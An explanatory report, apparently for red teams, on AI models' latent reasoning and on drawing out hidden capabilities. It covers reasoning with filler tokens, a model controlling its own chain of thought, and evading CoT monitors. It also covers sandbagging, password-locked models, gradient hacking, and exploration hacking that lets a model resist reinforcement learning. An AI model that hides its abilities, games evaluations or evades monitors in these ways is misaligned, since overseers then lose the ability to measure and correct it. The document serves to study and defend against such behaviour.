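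AISI's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which doesn't depend on invented benchmarks, shows an 8.6-fold increase, or just over three doublings. On the *Think Fast* trend, that increase would have taken more than three years. Contamination could account for some of it, but would have to account for a great deal to bring Astra back to the trend, and Astra improved on puzzles and look-up chains as well as on mathematics. A large jump seems well established, but one model isn't enough to show whether later models will keep up the faster pace.

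### Reasoning over meaningless text

A model that writes no reasoning may still use other text in its prompt. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested this with filler tokens, which are fixed text unrelated to the problem, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or a list of animals. The model sees ten examples, each with a question, the filler and the right answer. It then gets a new question followed by the same filler, and has to answer immediately. Because the filler is the same for every question, it can't contain information about a particular answer.

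In an ordinary transformer, filler gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but it doesn't lengthen the longest chain of hidden steps. If accuracy goes up with filler, the model is probably using the extra positions.

Baherwani and colleagues look for three signs of what they call invisible reasoning: performance improves with filler, the improvement depends on the filler, and different models do best with different fillers. They take the third sign as evidence that the benefit comes from each model's internal representations and has little to do with what the words mean.

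The researchers found all three signs among the 13 models they tested. With counting numbers as filler, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, improved from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplying four-digit numbers. The same filler did not improve the results of Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model, on either task, though other fillers did. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic, but the researchers warn that this result may be skewed. They couldn't run the test in the same way because the model's provider doesn't let users write the start of its reply.

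The third sign is weaker evidence than the other two, because the same words could cue different behavior in two models. Something like this happened with the larger Qwen3.5-397B. When given lists of animals or fruits, it began to write at length instead of giving short answers, so its multiplication score fell from about 90% to nearly zero.

In a further experiment, the models had to multiply two numbers and, as a second task, reply "N/A" instead whenever the product met a hidden condition. For the easiest condition, that the product was odd, filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's share of correct "N/A" replies from 33.5% to 44.5% without making it less accurate on the remaining multiplication problems. It showed no significant gain on two harder conditions. Qwen3-235B improved far more on the easiest condition but got much worse at multiplying.

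The finding that matters for a red team is that nothing in the model's output showed it was checking for odd numbers. The check is very simple, though, since a person can do it by looking at whether both numbers end in an odd digit, without working out the product. Baherwani and colleagues used artificial tasks, and the gains were small next to those from a written chain of thought. They say they have shown a capability, but not a model evading a monitor in a realistic setting. In one of their tests, the benefit survived even when the filler positions had no access to the question, so extra work on the problem can't fully explain it.

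### Why the tests undershoot, and two remedies

A no-CoT score is a lower bound on the model's ability, like any other red-team result. Developers train reasoning models to think in writing, so the models have had little practice at answering immediately, and a poor score may reflect the unfamiliar format as much as a lack of ability. Single-token answers can also understate ability, because a model deployed in a company writes commands, code and messages, and each token it writes gives it another forward pass.

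Filler tokens are an easy way to recover some of the shortfall. When *Think Fast* added 500 counting numbers after each question, Astra's score rose by 12.4 points on competition mathematics, from a base of 77%, and by 3.7 points on graduate-level science questions. But on a numerical test of strategic scheming, ten filler tokens cut the score by 14 points. An evaluator therefore has to try several kinds and lengths of filler on each task, choose the best on one set of questions and report its score on another. Its score on the first set would overstate the model's ability, because the filler was chosen partly by luck.

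Supplying filler may lead evaluators to overestimate what the model could do for itself, which is what the competitiveness assumption concerns. A hostile model would not be given a sequence of counting numbers to use as filler. Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to let Qwen3-235B choose and write its own filler. The model soon developed strong preferences, but on multiplication its filler gave an advantage of only about one percentage point over no filler when it had eight tries at each problem. If other models are like this one, they gain less from filler they write themselves than from filler that outsiders supply.

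The second remedy is to fine-tune the model on answers alone. Evaluators train it on questions paired with correct answers, with all working left out, and then test it on new questions. If the model already had the ability but didn't use it by default, a small amount of this training should bring it out. If the score keeps rising through a long course of training, the model is probably learning something new, and the result overstates what it could do before training.

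The evidence on how well this works is thin. Baherwani and colleagues cite earlier work by Deng and colleagues, who removed the written steps from a model's training examples a few at a time. The model ended up solving more than half of a set of school-level word problems with no visible reasoning. Fine-tuning can therefore move reasoning out of the text, though this kind of gradual training teaches the model new skills as well as eliciting those it already has. Baherwani and colleagues also tried to train Qwen3-235B to get more out of filler, but neither supervised fine-tuning nor RL gave a benefit that lasted into testing. They tested only filler, on one model, so their results don't rule out a gain from training on plain answers. For now, an evaluator who uses this method should report the scores before and after training and the amount of training used. Both remedies also assume that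 the model is trying to do well.

The tests can also overestimate how much a model can reason without writing. Contamination can inflate the results, and so can tasks that take a person ten minutes because they involve looking things up or reading a long text. A model does these things almost instantly, so getting such a task right doesn't necessarily mean it has done ten minutes' worth of hidden thinking.

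### Control over the written reasoning

No-CoT tests measure what a model can do without writing any reasoning. A related worry is that models that do write out their reasoning may be able to control what they write. Researchers call this ability CoT controllability, and they measure it by giving the model a problem and a rule that its reasoning must follow. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes an example in which the model must answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. The score is the share of chains of thought that obey the rule.

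Until recently, models scored reassuringly low on tests of whether they could control their chains of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI and several universities published CoT-Control, a suite of more than 13,000 such tests. GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled only 0.3% of its chains of thought when they were 10,000 characters long. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", noted that it had used the word and then used it four more times. The Decoder gives the highest score of any model as 36.1%, while Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives it as 15.4%, but the models mostly failed by either figure.

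Astra mostly succeeds. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, the system card reports these scores:

| Model | Chains of thought that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The restriction on length matters because a rule is harder to keep over long reasoning, and Astra tends to write less than its predecessors. Comparing chains of similar length removes that advantage, and Astra still does much better. Because of the restriction, 60.9% isn't a general rate. In its own test, AISI found that Astra kept to the rule in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%, and that control fell sharply in longer reasoning.

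OpenAI found that controllability rose together with no-CoT ability. Greater no-CoT ability could lead to greater controllability, because a rule that disrupts written reasoning also disrupts the thinking of a model that needs it to reach the answer, while a model that doesn't need it can write almost anything there. In one example from the system card, Astra was told to think about something else while answering a history question. It described a quiet, sunlit room and then gave the right answer. The question needed only a fact from memory, however, so the example doesn't show that Astra can do difficult reasoning while writing about something else.

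A red team learns less from reading a model's reasoning if the model can control what it writes there. Forty lines of apparent struggle were some evidence that a low score was honest, assuming the model couldn't easily have faked them. With Astra, a red team has to argue for that assumption. However, the tests measure whether a model shapes its reasoning when told to, and a model that can do so won't necessarily do it unasked.

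### What raises both abilities

In November 2026, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), which found that no-CoT ability rises with lower base-model perplexity and with some changes in architecture. The study also found that CoT controllability can rise with RL and with training on data generated by other models.

A base model is a language model that has learned to predict text but has had no further training. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts. For a text of N tokens:

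perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token) )

where p(token) is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight options each time. Lower is better.

The link between perplexity and no-CoT ability makes sense because next-token prediction also tests a model without written reasoning. The model gets one forward pass per token, and sometimes the next token is the result of something the writer worked out elsewhere, such as the total on a bill. To predict such tokens well, a model has to get better at working things out without writing out the steps. But perplexity also falls when a model learns more facts or picks up an author's style, so the link is probably loose.

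Developers try to lower perplexity with every new base model, since lower perplexity is most of what makes a base model better. If no-CoT ability is even loosely connected to perplexity, it should keep rising without looping or neuralese. A reviewer therefore can't reuse an old model's no-CoT results for a new model just because the two have the same opaque serial depth. But a developer knows a base model's perplexity before the later stages of training begin, and could use it as an early sign that the tests need repeating.

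In the March study, larger models had more control over their reasoning, but OpenAI reported that control decreased with longer reasoning and with additional training. The Decoder reported that one common kind of RL reduced control more than tenfold. With Astra, OpenAI saw control increase over the course of RL, which it hadn't seen in earlier models. The system card says the company was fairly confident that it hadn't put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought through grading, and quite confident that the architecture wasn't responsible for the difference. A red team therefore can't assume that a model's reasoning will stay as hard to control after further RL, and has to measure it again after training.

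An Inc. Russia article on the November study cites an earlier OpenAI finding that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power to run, so a company that serves millions of requests has a financial reason to choose the model that writes less.

Pachocki and colleagues call the two abilities "imperfect proxies" for how well people can monitor a model, but they conclude that models will get harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor, which is one reason for the caution. Direct tests of evasion therefore remain necessary. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the newest model, GPT-6.2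 Astra, evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

### Planning spread over many actions

A time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes is not far short of the hour that Redwood Research gives a very able person to find a near-optimal strategy. Redwood's evaluations already assume that the model can plan unseen, so Astra's results make that worst case look realistic but don't undermine the method. They are a much bigger problem for an evaluation that relies on reading the model's plan. However, puzzles and mathematics differ from planning against safeguards. The benchmark closest to such planning, the open-ended scheming test on which Astra scored 85%, had only 97 questions and didn't yield a usable time horizon.

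The larger difficulty is that all these tests ask for a single answer to a single problem, while a working agent may take hundreds of actions. If it takes 200 and can do the equivalent of 15 minutes' unwritten thinking before each, that adds up to 50 hours. The agent couldn't use those hours as a person would on a 50-hour project, because in an ordinary transformer the conclusions it reaches before one action can't pass directly into the start of its thinking about the next. But its commands and their results stay in view as text, so later steps can build on earlier ones, and it can work out the same short plan again whenever it needs to.

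Two commenters on the Astra estimate disagreed about how much this matters. One thought that even four minutes of planning was enough for a model to look for opportunities while appearing harmless, and that it could do this any number of times during a long task. The other replied that 15 to 60 minutes wouldn't be enough for real long-term planning or for getting past good monitors, if the company was moderately competent and the figures weren't too low, but he still found the trend extremely worrying.

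The best evidence on the second side comes from an experiment in the system card. OpenAI chose math problems that Astra needs 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of output to solve, and asked it to solve them secretly while doing programming work. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always noticed. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide reasoning that a task requires, and that the risk may be largely confined to tasks it can do without a chain of thought.

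That conclusion holds for a problem that has to be solved in one piece. But a long plan may break down into steps that each fall well within the horizon, so that the model doesn't have to write anything revealing at any step. Having the plan in advance also seems to help. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, Astra was especially good at keeping a forbidden task out of its written reasoning when it had step-by-step instructions. AISI didn't manage to complete any tests of Astra's monitorability as an agent, and the *Think Fast* benchmarks don't include long sequences of actions.

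A red team can measure this more directly by running its own attack task with and without written reasoning, giving the model the same plan and tools each time, and comparing how often the simulated harm succeeds. If the success rates are about the same, the model doesn't need written reasoning to carry out that plan, whatever its time horizon on puzzles. The comparison doesn't show whether the model could have come up with the plan unaided over many steps. To test that, the red team would have to withhold the plan, turn off written reasoning and let the model work through the whole task.

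## Choosing an elicitation method when only outputs can be read

A red team can try to get better performance out of a model by prompting it and giving it tools, by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or by reinforcement learning (RL). Prompting depends on the model performing well when asked, SFT depends on good examples from people or other models, and RL depends on good attempts by the model itself. If the reasoning is latent, the red team can still ask for good results and score them, but it can no longer show the model how to think.

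### What each method takes on trust

In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger set out what an evaluator must assume to trust each kind of result. An evaluator who only prompts the model must assume that it isn't gaming the test. The model faces no penalty for wrong answers, so if it recognises a test, it can give whatever answers suit it. Hubinger doubts that more realistic tests would solve this, because checking whether a situation is genuine can be easier than faking one, and a cautious model could treat everything as a test until it saw very strong evidence to the contrary.

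That principle may not hold for every task, but models notice tests more often than they used to. In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research reported awareness rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with RL.

Hubinger assumes that the model isn't exploration hacking in evaluations that use RL, and that it isn't gradient hacking in those that use SFT. Gradient hacking means thinking in ways that steer how training changes the model. He applies the SFT assumption only when the training examples and test questions come from the same pool, as when an evaluator randomly splits a set of multiple-choice questions, trains the model on one part and tests it on the other. Hubinger thinks evaluators can probably trust these results until models are well beyond human ability, because gradient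 hacking would require very detailed knowledge of how training affects the model's own workings. He makes an exception for models that can edit their own weights or record commitments in a database.

Another talk, *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, gives the intuition behind this confidence. A model has a lot of control over the words it produces. But the training algorithm calculates how to adjust the network to make a given answer more likely, and the model's deliberation about what to say plays no part in that calculation.

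*Red vs Blue, but for Evals* arranges the same methods as levels of a game between evaluators and a scheming model:

| Level | Method | What the evaluators need | How the model could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompting | Only the task | Recognise the test and hold back |
| 2 | RL | An accurate score | Exploration hacking |
| 3 | SFT | Examples from the same pool as the test | Gradient hacking |

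For many dangerous abilities, evaluators can't get past the first level. They can ask a model for persuasive text, for example, but have no easy way to check how many real people it would persuade. *Red vs Blue* predicts that as models get better at recognising tests, results from prompting will remain useful to science but will no longer support a safety argument.

Prompting is still the natural place to start. It takes few resources and, unlike fine-tuning the bare model, shows what the model can do with tools and other software around it. But latent reasoning makes prompting less efficient, because the red team can no longer read the model's reasoning to find where a prompt went wrong. It might see only that one prompt scored 12% and another 15%, so it has to search by trial and error.

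### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested SFT and RL on abilities that they had hidden themselves. They trained a capable model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. Unlike evaluators of a real model, they knew how well the model could perform, from its score with the password, so they could measure how much of the hidden ability each method recovered.

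The main experiments used models with 7 billion parameters, and for most tasks the weak model had 1 billion. The tasks were writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining bugs in code and answering multiple-choice exam questions.

With good demonstrations, SFT needed very little data. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The exam questions needed a few hundred, probably because a one-letter answer carries little information. Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked other subjects too, even when each had its own password.

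Poor demonstrations limited performance no matter how many the researchers used. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often fell far short of what they could do with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions from an evaluation in which Anthropic trained Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. On the bug-explaining task, even correct reference answers left a large gap, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well. Answers written by the strong version of the same model closed the gap. Good demonstrations therefore have to be correct and suit the model.

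For RL, the researchers supplied no good answers and rewarded the locked model for each correct answer it produced. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and bug-explaining, but only when the locked model already succeeded occasionally. RL worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a 1-billion-parameter model that almost never found a solution. It failed completely when the locked model produced random tokens.

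Simple arithmetic explains why the starting point matters so much. If each attempt has a chance p of being good enough to reinforce, the chance of at least one good attempt among N is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

One of the RL methods generated 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, for a total of 32,000. If each answer had a fixed one in 10,000 chance of being good, the chance of getting at least one good answer would be 96%. At one in a million, it would be 3%. A model that deliberately avoids good answers can push the chance of each answer being good close to zero. Demonstrations can raise it again, and the researchers often got high scores in fewer steps when they used SFT on middling demonstrations before RL.

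These results probably make elicitation look easier than it would be with a real sandbagging model. The researchers had just trained the strong behaviour into the model, so it may have been unusually easy to recover, and the lock was a simple rule with no mechanism for resisting training. In two of the four tasks, even training on the weak model's own answers raised the score slightly, which suggests that training partly weakened the lock even without strong answers to learn from. With tiny models that had the lock from the start of their training, SFT still worked but needed two to four times as much data.

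### Later tests on larger models

*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and others (2025), continued this work with two new model organisms. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a few examples again recovered the hidden abilities, and so did training the models to stop refusing requests. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tests its method on the same two models and calls SFT the most widely adopted approach. But *The Elicitation Game* and the 2024 study both used models that don't reason at length, so neither shows how well SFT would work on a model that thinks for thousands of steps before answering.

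In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used a model about ten times larger, Llama 3.3 70B, and made the hidden abilities harder to find. They built two underperforming models, Cedar and Oak, and gave them to a separate team along with harmless ones.

Prompting hardly helped. The team tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, some deliberately irrelevant, such as Bible verses, but Cedar improved less than some of the harmless models did. SFT on one correct demonstration recovered the full hidden performance of both models, although the result for Oak came from a follow-up after the game.

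Training against refusals, which had worked in *The Elicitation Game*, produced no gain here. Taylor and colleagues point out that earlier researchers often used training data much closer to the test questions. Transfer between tasks was also unreliable. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and training it on one usually improved the others. Oak underperformed only on a set of computer security exercises, and training it on other tasks didn't improve its performance on those. A red team therefore can't count on training on an easy, harmless task to unlock the ability it cares about.

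Oak's result also shows how SFT can overshoot. The password raised its score on the security exercises by 13 percentage points, while SFT on one demonstration raised it by about 35. The extra gain may have come from a skill that Oak already had but the password didn't bring out, or from one that it learned from the demonstration. The researchers also selected the stage of training with the highest test score, which tends to raise the figure. *Red vs Blue* argues that fine-tuning rarely adds new abilities, because the training before it is so much larger, but concedes that it sometimes does.

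SFT may be less practical for newer models. Taylor and colleagues warn that reasoning models often develop distinctive styles of reasoning, which fine-tuning on another model's demonstrations could disrupt. For open-ended work such as research, good demonstrations may not exist.

### Where human demonstrations stop

Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* states the limit of SFT as the lower of two quantities. Write q for the quality of the demonstrations and i for the level that the model reaches when it imitates them. Then SFT can guarantee a performance of only:

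min(q, i)

Suppose a red team uses grandmasters' games to train a model that may be hiding its strength at chess. If the model then plays like a grandmaster, that level is only a lower bound on its ability. It may have been far stronger all along, because the training only taught it to imitate grandmasters. If it still plays worse than a grandmaster, Redwood Research concludes that its true ability was probably below that level too.

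The second inference is safe only if the model would attack the safeguards roughly as people do. Redwood Research itself notes that people and AI systems might have very different best strategies, so a model could fail to imitate human hackers and still succeed by dividing up the problem in its own way. Suppose human experts get past a set of safeguards in 30% of trials, and the model does so in 10% when it copies their method. If its own method would have succeeded in 25%, then SFT gives r = 10% while m = 25%. This is the same gap as in the invented example at the start, and more demonstrations of the human method wouldn't close it.

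People can sometimes supply a demonstration without knowing the answer. *Red vs Blue* describes how researchers trained GPT-4.1 to tell its own code from code by other models. The correct labels came from a record of which model had written what, so no person had to be good at the task. Similarly, the protein model AlphaFold could learn to do better than people because its training labels didn't depend on human judgement. This works for tasks with a single answer to classify or predict, but a long series of actions has no such label for each step.

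RL isn't limited to human performance, because it rewards whatever scores well. In the video game Q*bert, a program trained only on its score found a bug that earned it a huge number of points. An evaluation based on expert play would probably have missed that bug. But the model has to find the good strategy itself, and a scheming model may choose not to try it.

Hubinger therefore suggests using SFT on weak demonstrations first, then RL to look for stronger performance. A model resisting elicitation would have to identify which problems people could have demonstrated, because poor performance on those would stand out. Sometimes these problems would be easy to identify, and the combination would then lose much of its advantage.

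### What latent reasoning takes away

When a model reasons in words, a training example can include the reasoning. It consists of a question x, some written steps y₁ to y_T and an answer a. SFT adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

loss = −Σ ln p(y_t | x, earlier steps) − ln p(a | x, all steps)

Each p is the probability the model assigns to the next piece of the example, so every step has its own target. If the model goes wrong at the fourth step, a person can correct that step, keep the rest and train on the result. The red team can also insert a good passage into an otherwise ordinary attempt, or copy reasoning from a different model.

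If the steps are latent, they are internal vectors, h₁ to h_L, and nobody can write down what the correct vector at the fourth step would have been. Only the last term is left:

loss = −ln p(a | x, h₁ … h_L)

Training on the answer still changes the hidden steps, because the calculation that adjusts the network runs back through them. But it favours whatever leads to the right answer, whether sound reasoning, a shortcut or memory. Suppose a task takes 20 hidden steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. It will get all 20 right in about 36% of attempts (0.95²⁰), and a wrong answer won't show which step failed. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), notes that latent reasoning has no built-in mechanism for guiding, inspecting or correcting it, and that it often fails silently.

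Demonstrations by other models don't solve the problem, because one model generally can't interpret another's internal vectors. Redwood Research warns that if models reason in neuralese (internal vectors instead of text), developers may completely lose the option of training a model on reasoning it didn't produce itself. A red team could still train the model on correct answers or recorded actions, but for a hard task, most of what it could learn from a demonstration may be in the reasoning.

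However, Li and colleagues find that most latent-reasoning methods still rely on written reasoning during training. COCONUT, for example, learns from written steps before internal vectors replace them. A developer that had kept an earlier version of such a model could, in principle, correct its reasoning while it was still in words and then repeat the conversion. This would be expensive, and the red team would be testing a related model instead of the one the developer plans to deploy. The methods in the survey also come mostly from small models, and larger ones may not need to learn from written steps.

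The choice also depends on how much of the model's reasoning happens outside text. A looped model that still writes a chain of thought can learn from corrected text in the usual way, but the text covers only part of its reasoning. After SFT, it might reproduce the demonstrated text but reach its answers in some other way.

In principle, RL doesn't need readable reasoning, because it scores results and ignores how the model reached them. But the red team can no longer reward promising reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, or start the model off with a few well-chosen thoughts. RL may also have less varied attempts to learn from. A model that writes out its reasoning usually picks each word partly at random, so two attempts at the same problem can soon diverge. If the latent steps involve no random choice, every attempt at a problem shares the same hidden reasoning up to the first visible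 output. Li and colleagues consider it an advantage that vectors can hold several lines of thought at once, but this may not help RL, which learns by comparing separate attempts.

The choice of method therefore depends even more on how well the red team can score results. SFT on good reasoning can make up for a rough score if the model writes out its reasoning. Training a latent reasoner may have to rely on the rough score alone, and RL will reinforce whatever scores well.

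### Choosing by two questions

A red team can narrow the choice by asking whether a program can score success and whether people can demonstrate it. The answers may differ between parts of a task, so it makes sense to ask about each part separately. For instance, a program can check whether code works but not whether a plan for the following month is good. It also makes sense to combine training with the tools the model would have in deployment.

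If both answers are no, the red team has to rely on prompting and on indirect evidence, such as the model's performance on related tasks or the results of weaker models that evaluators trust. *Red vs Blue* expects such inferences to be "mostly vibes" in practice, and Oak shows how a related task can mislead. A low score then gives very little information about the model. People can still write the plan, as in Redwood Research's evaluations, but nobody can reliably train the model to carry it out.

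| Can a program score success? | Can people demonstrate it? | Method | What a low score means | If the reasoning is latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | SFT, then RL | Fairly good evidence of low ability, if the model was exploring | Demonstrate answers and actions only, and rely more on RL |
| Yes | No | RL, after SFT on weak demonstrations if there are any | Little, until the red team has checked for resistance | The red team can't read the attempts for signs of effort |
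| No | Yes | SFT, with people grading a sample | Low ability at the human method, perhaps not at the model's own | Training may teach the form of an answer without the thinking behind it |
| No | No | Prompting with tools, and SFT or RL on related tasks | Almost nothing | The red team also loses the written ideas that it could have developed |

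## Checking whether the model is resisting reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the red team's main tool for tasks that a program can score but people can't demonstrate. If a model still does badly after a long run of RL, it may lack the ability, or it may have been exploration hacking, which means avoiding the attempts that training would have reinforced. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) formally defined this behavior and studied it in experiments, first on a fairly small model that they had trained to resist RL and then on leading commercial models.

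### Why RL misses what the model doesn't try

Because RL can strengthen only what the model attempts, even a long run can miss an ability that the model rarely shows. Suppose a red team trains a model for 500 steps, with 40 tasks at each step and eight attempts at each task. That makes 160,000 attempts. If each attempt has a chance p of showing the behaviour the red team is looking for, then, by the same arithmetic as in the previous section, the chance that it never appears is:

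(1 − p)^160,000

If p is one in ten thousand, the red team should see the behaviour about 16 times, and the chance of missing it is about one in nine million. If p is one in a million, the chance of missing it is about 85%. A model with either value of p would score close to zero before training, so the red team couldn't tell the two apart by their scores. It would need about three million attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer behaviour at least once.

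These figures assume that p stays constant. In a real run, reinforcing a success makes the next one more likely, so a few early successes can make p rise quickly. A model that has no early successes misses this early rise.

Seeing a good attempt isn't always enough either, because the algorithm also needs something to compare it with. Jang and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method for training reasoning models. GRPO takes a group of attempts at the same prompt and gives each one an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of the group:

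Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, μ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about 2.6, and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the scores, and only the penalty for drifting away from the original model remains in GRPO's formula. In the example with p at one in ten thousand, about 16 of the 20,000 groups would contain a success, and the model would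 learn only from the scores in those groups.

Finer-grained scores change this considerably. Suppose the task is to write a program, and the reward is the share of ten tests it passes. Eight poor attempts might pass 1, 2, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1 and 2 tests. An all-or-nothing score would give all of them zero, but with partial credit the attempt that passed three tests gets an advantage of about 1.9. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, a small difference among bad attempts can update the model almost as strongly as a complete success among failures.

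### The definition and its three reward curves

Jang and colleagues informally define exploration hacking as a model strategically changing what it tries during RL to influence the outcome of training. Their formal definition starts from the versions of the model that the developer hopes training will produce. For each prompt x, the target attempts T*(x) are those that at least one of these versions would make with at least a chosen probability. A model that isn't yet one of these versions is exploration hacking if it meets two conditions.

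The first condition is systematic under-sampling. On a non-negligible part of the training prompts, the model almost never makes a target attempt:

P(attempt in T*(x), given x) ≈ 0

The second condition is latent capability, meaning that the model could make such attempts. Evaluators can show this by finding a similar prompt x′ on which it often does:

P(attempt in T*(x′), given x′) ≫ 0

They can also show it by finding a model with nearly the same weights that makes target attempts on the original prompts. (The weights are the numbers that training adjusts.)

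A low score after RL is evidence only for the first condition. The second condition, which distinguishes a model that won't do a task from one that can't, is much harder to establish, because a red team that already had a prompt to elicit the ability wouldn't need RL to find it. Jang and colleagues offer their two tests of latent capability as possible heuristics and invite improvements. The test based on nearby weights depends on how much change counts as "nearby". If evaluators allow too much, they will count abilities that the change itself added.

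Neither formal condition requires intent, although the plain definition includes the word "strategically". The password-locked models of the previous section would meet both conditions without planning anything. Intent makes little difference to a single red-team score, since r is too low either way. It matters more for predicting the model's behavior on other tasks, because a model with a motive may hold back on new tasks where doing so serves that motive, while a simple lock may not carry over to them.

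Jang and colleagues divide exploration hacking into three types, which show up differently in the reward curve, the plot of average reward over training.

| Type | What the model does | Reward curve | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete under-exploration | Avoids all high-scoring attempts | Stays flat | The model lacks the ability, or the training setup is broken |
| Instrumental partial under-exploration | Improves, but settles well below its best | Rises, then levels off early | The model has reached its limit |
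| Terminal partial under-exploration | Earns its reward only in ways that preserve some behaviour it prefers | May rise as high as in honest training | Training worked |

A curve that rises and then levels off gives the red team less reason to look further than a flat one, because it looks like a successful run. In the invented example from the start, the developer accepts a success rate of up to 15% and the model could manage 25% by itself. If RL lifts the red team's score from 10% to 14% and the curve then levels off, the developer will probably deploy the model. Jang and colleagues describe this case as a model that allows some improvement but stays below the threshold at which developers would act.

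The terminal type may not lower the score. It mainly threatens training meant to change a model's values, because the model can get a full score while keeping its original values. Jang and colleagues note debate about whether this should count as exploration hacking. It would matter in a control evaluation if a model reached a high success rate by one route and never showed the red team another that new safeguards wouldn't stop.

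For any of the three types to happen, Jang and colleagues argue, a model needs five things:

- training awareness, meaning that it recognises it is in RL and that its scores will change it
- an inclination to reason strategically about its situation
- the ability to work out an effective strategy
- an inclination to act on that strategy
- RL resistance, the ability to keep the strategy up while training changes its weights

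Each component requires the ones before it. Jang and colleagues did not test the first, training awareness, which existing benchmarks already measure. They looked for the middle three in commercial models and tested the last by building models that had it.

### What a resisting model looks like during training

Jang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, to underperform on particular tasks, then used RL to try to recover the hidden ability. The tasks came from KernelBench, which tests writing fast code for graphics chips, BigCodeBench, which tests general-purpose Python programming, and WMDP-Bio, which uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous biological knowledge. They counted a model as resisting only if the same RL procedure worked on an unmodified model, or on the same model in a different context. Any red team that sees no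 improvement from RL needs a control of this kind, because a badly chosen training setting can also prevent improvement.

Instructions alone produced little lasting resistance. Jang and colleagues found that a model only told to underperform on KernelBench returned to full performance within 100 training steps, while a version trained to resist stayed well below that level for more than 500. They attribute the instructed model's recovery to its inconsistent underperformance and to how quickly prompt-dependent behaviour fades once RL starts to change the weights.

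The BigCodeBench results show that a red team can underestimate a model's ability if it ends RL while the score is still rising. Three instructed versions solved between 5% and 11% of the problems at the start, compared with about 50% for the model when it was trying. After 150 steps of RL, they solved 17% to 21% and were still improving. Jang and colleagues reasonably count this as a failure to resist, but a red team that stopped at step 150 would have reported less than half of the model's ability.

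On WMDP-Bio, where guessing gives 25%, RL raised one trained version above 50% and left another at chance. The version that stayed at chance failed more uniformly, as the advantage formula would predict. With larger groups of attempts, it usually stayed near chance for long periods, but in one run it stopped resisting after about 500 steps. *Resisting RL Elicitation of Biosecurity Capabilities*, a 2025 workshop paper on the same model and questions, had also warned that such resistance can fail under certain conditions.

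The most realistic versions held back only when something in the prompt pointed to a safety evaluation. On BigCodeBench, one of them passed about 20% of test cases in this targeted context and about 65% in ordinary contexts, the same as the unmodified model. When Jang and colleagues had trained the resistance in thoroughly, the model's score in the targeted context stayed flat throughout RL, but when they had trained it in only lightly, RL raised the score to two or three times its starting value. Even the thoroughly trained version gained some points on new problems, about as many as in ordinary contexts.

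A second version of this kind answered WMDP-Bio questions with the help of a search tool. During RL, its accuracy rose in ordinary contexts and fell in the targeted one, although correct answers earned a reward in both. Tests on virology questions from another benchmark showed the same pattern. The scoring rule may partly explain why accuracy fell instead of staying flat. It also gave some credit for using the search tool, and the model learned to search more in both contexts, so it could earn more reward in the targeted context while answering worse. The model was also hiding only a modest amount of ability. Before RL it got 80% of the questions right in the targeted context, while an ordinary model reached 98% after RL.

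An evaluator who looks only at average reward could miss a result like this. If a tenth of the training prompts come from the targeted context, a large improvement on the rest will hide a decline there. The red team should plot a separate reward curve for each kind of prompt, including prompts that look like a test and prompts that look like ordinary work. That works only if the red team has guessed which feature of the prompt matters, which Jang and colleagues didn't have to do because they had chosen the feature themselves.

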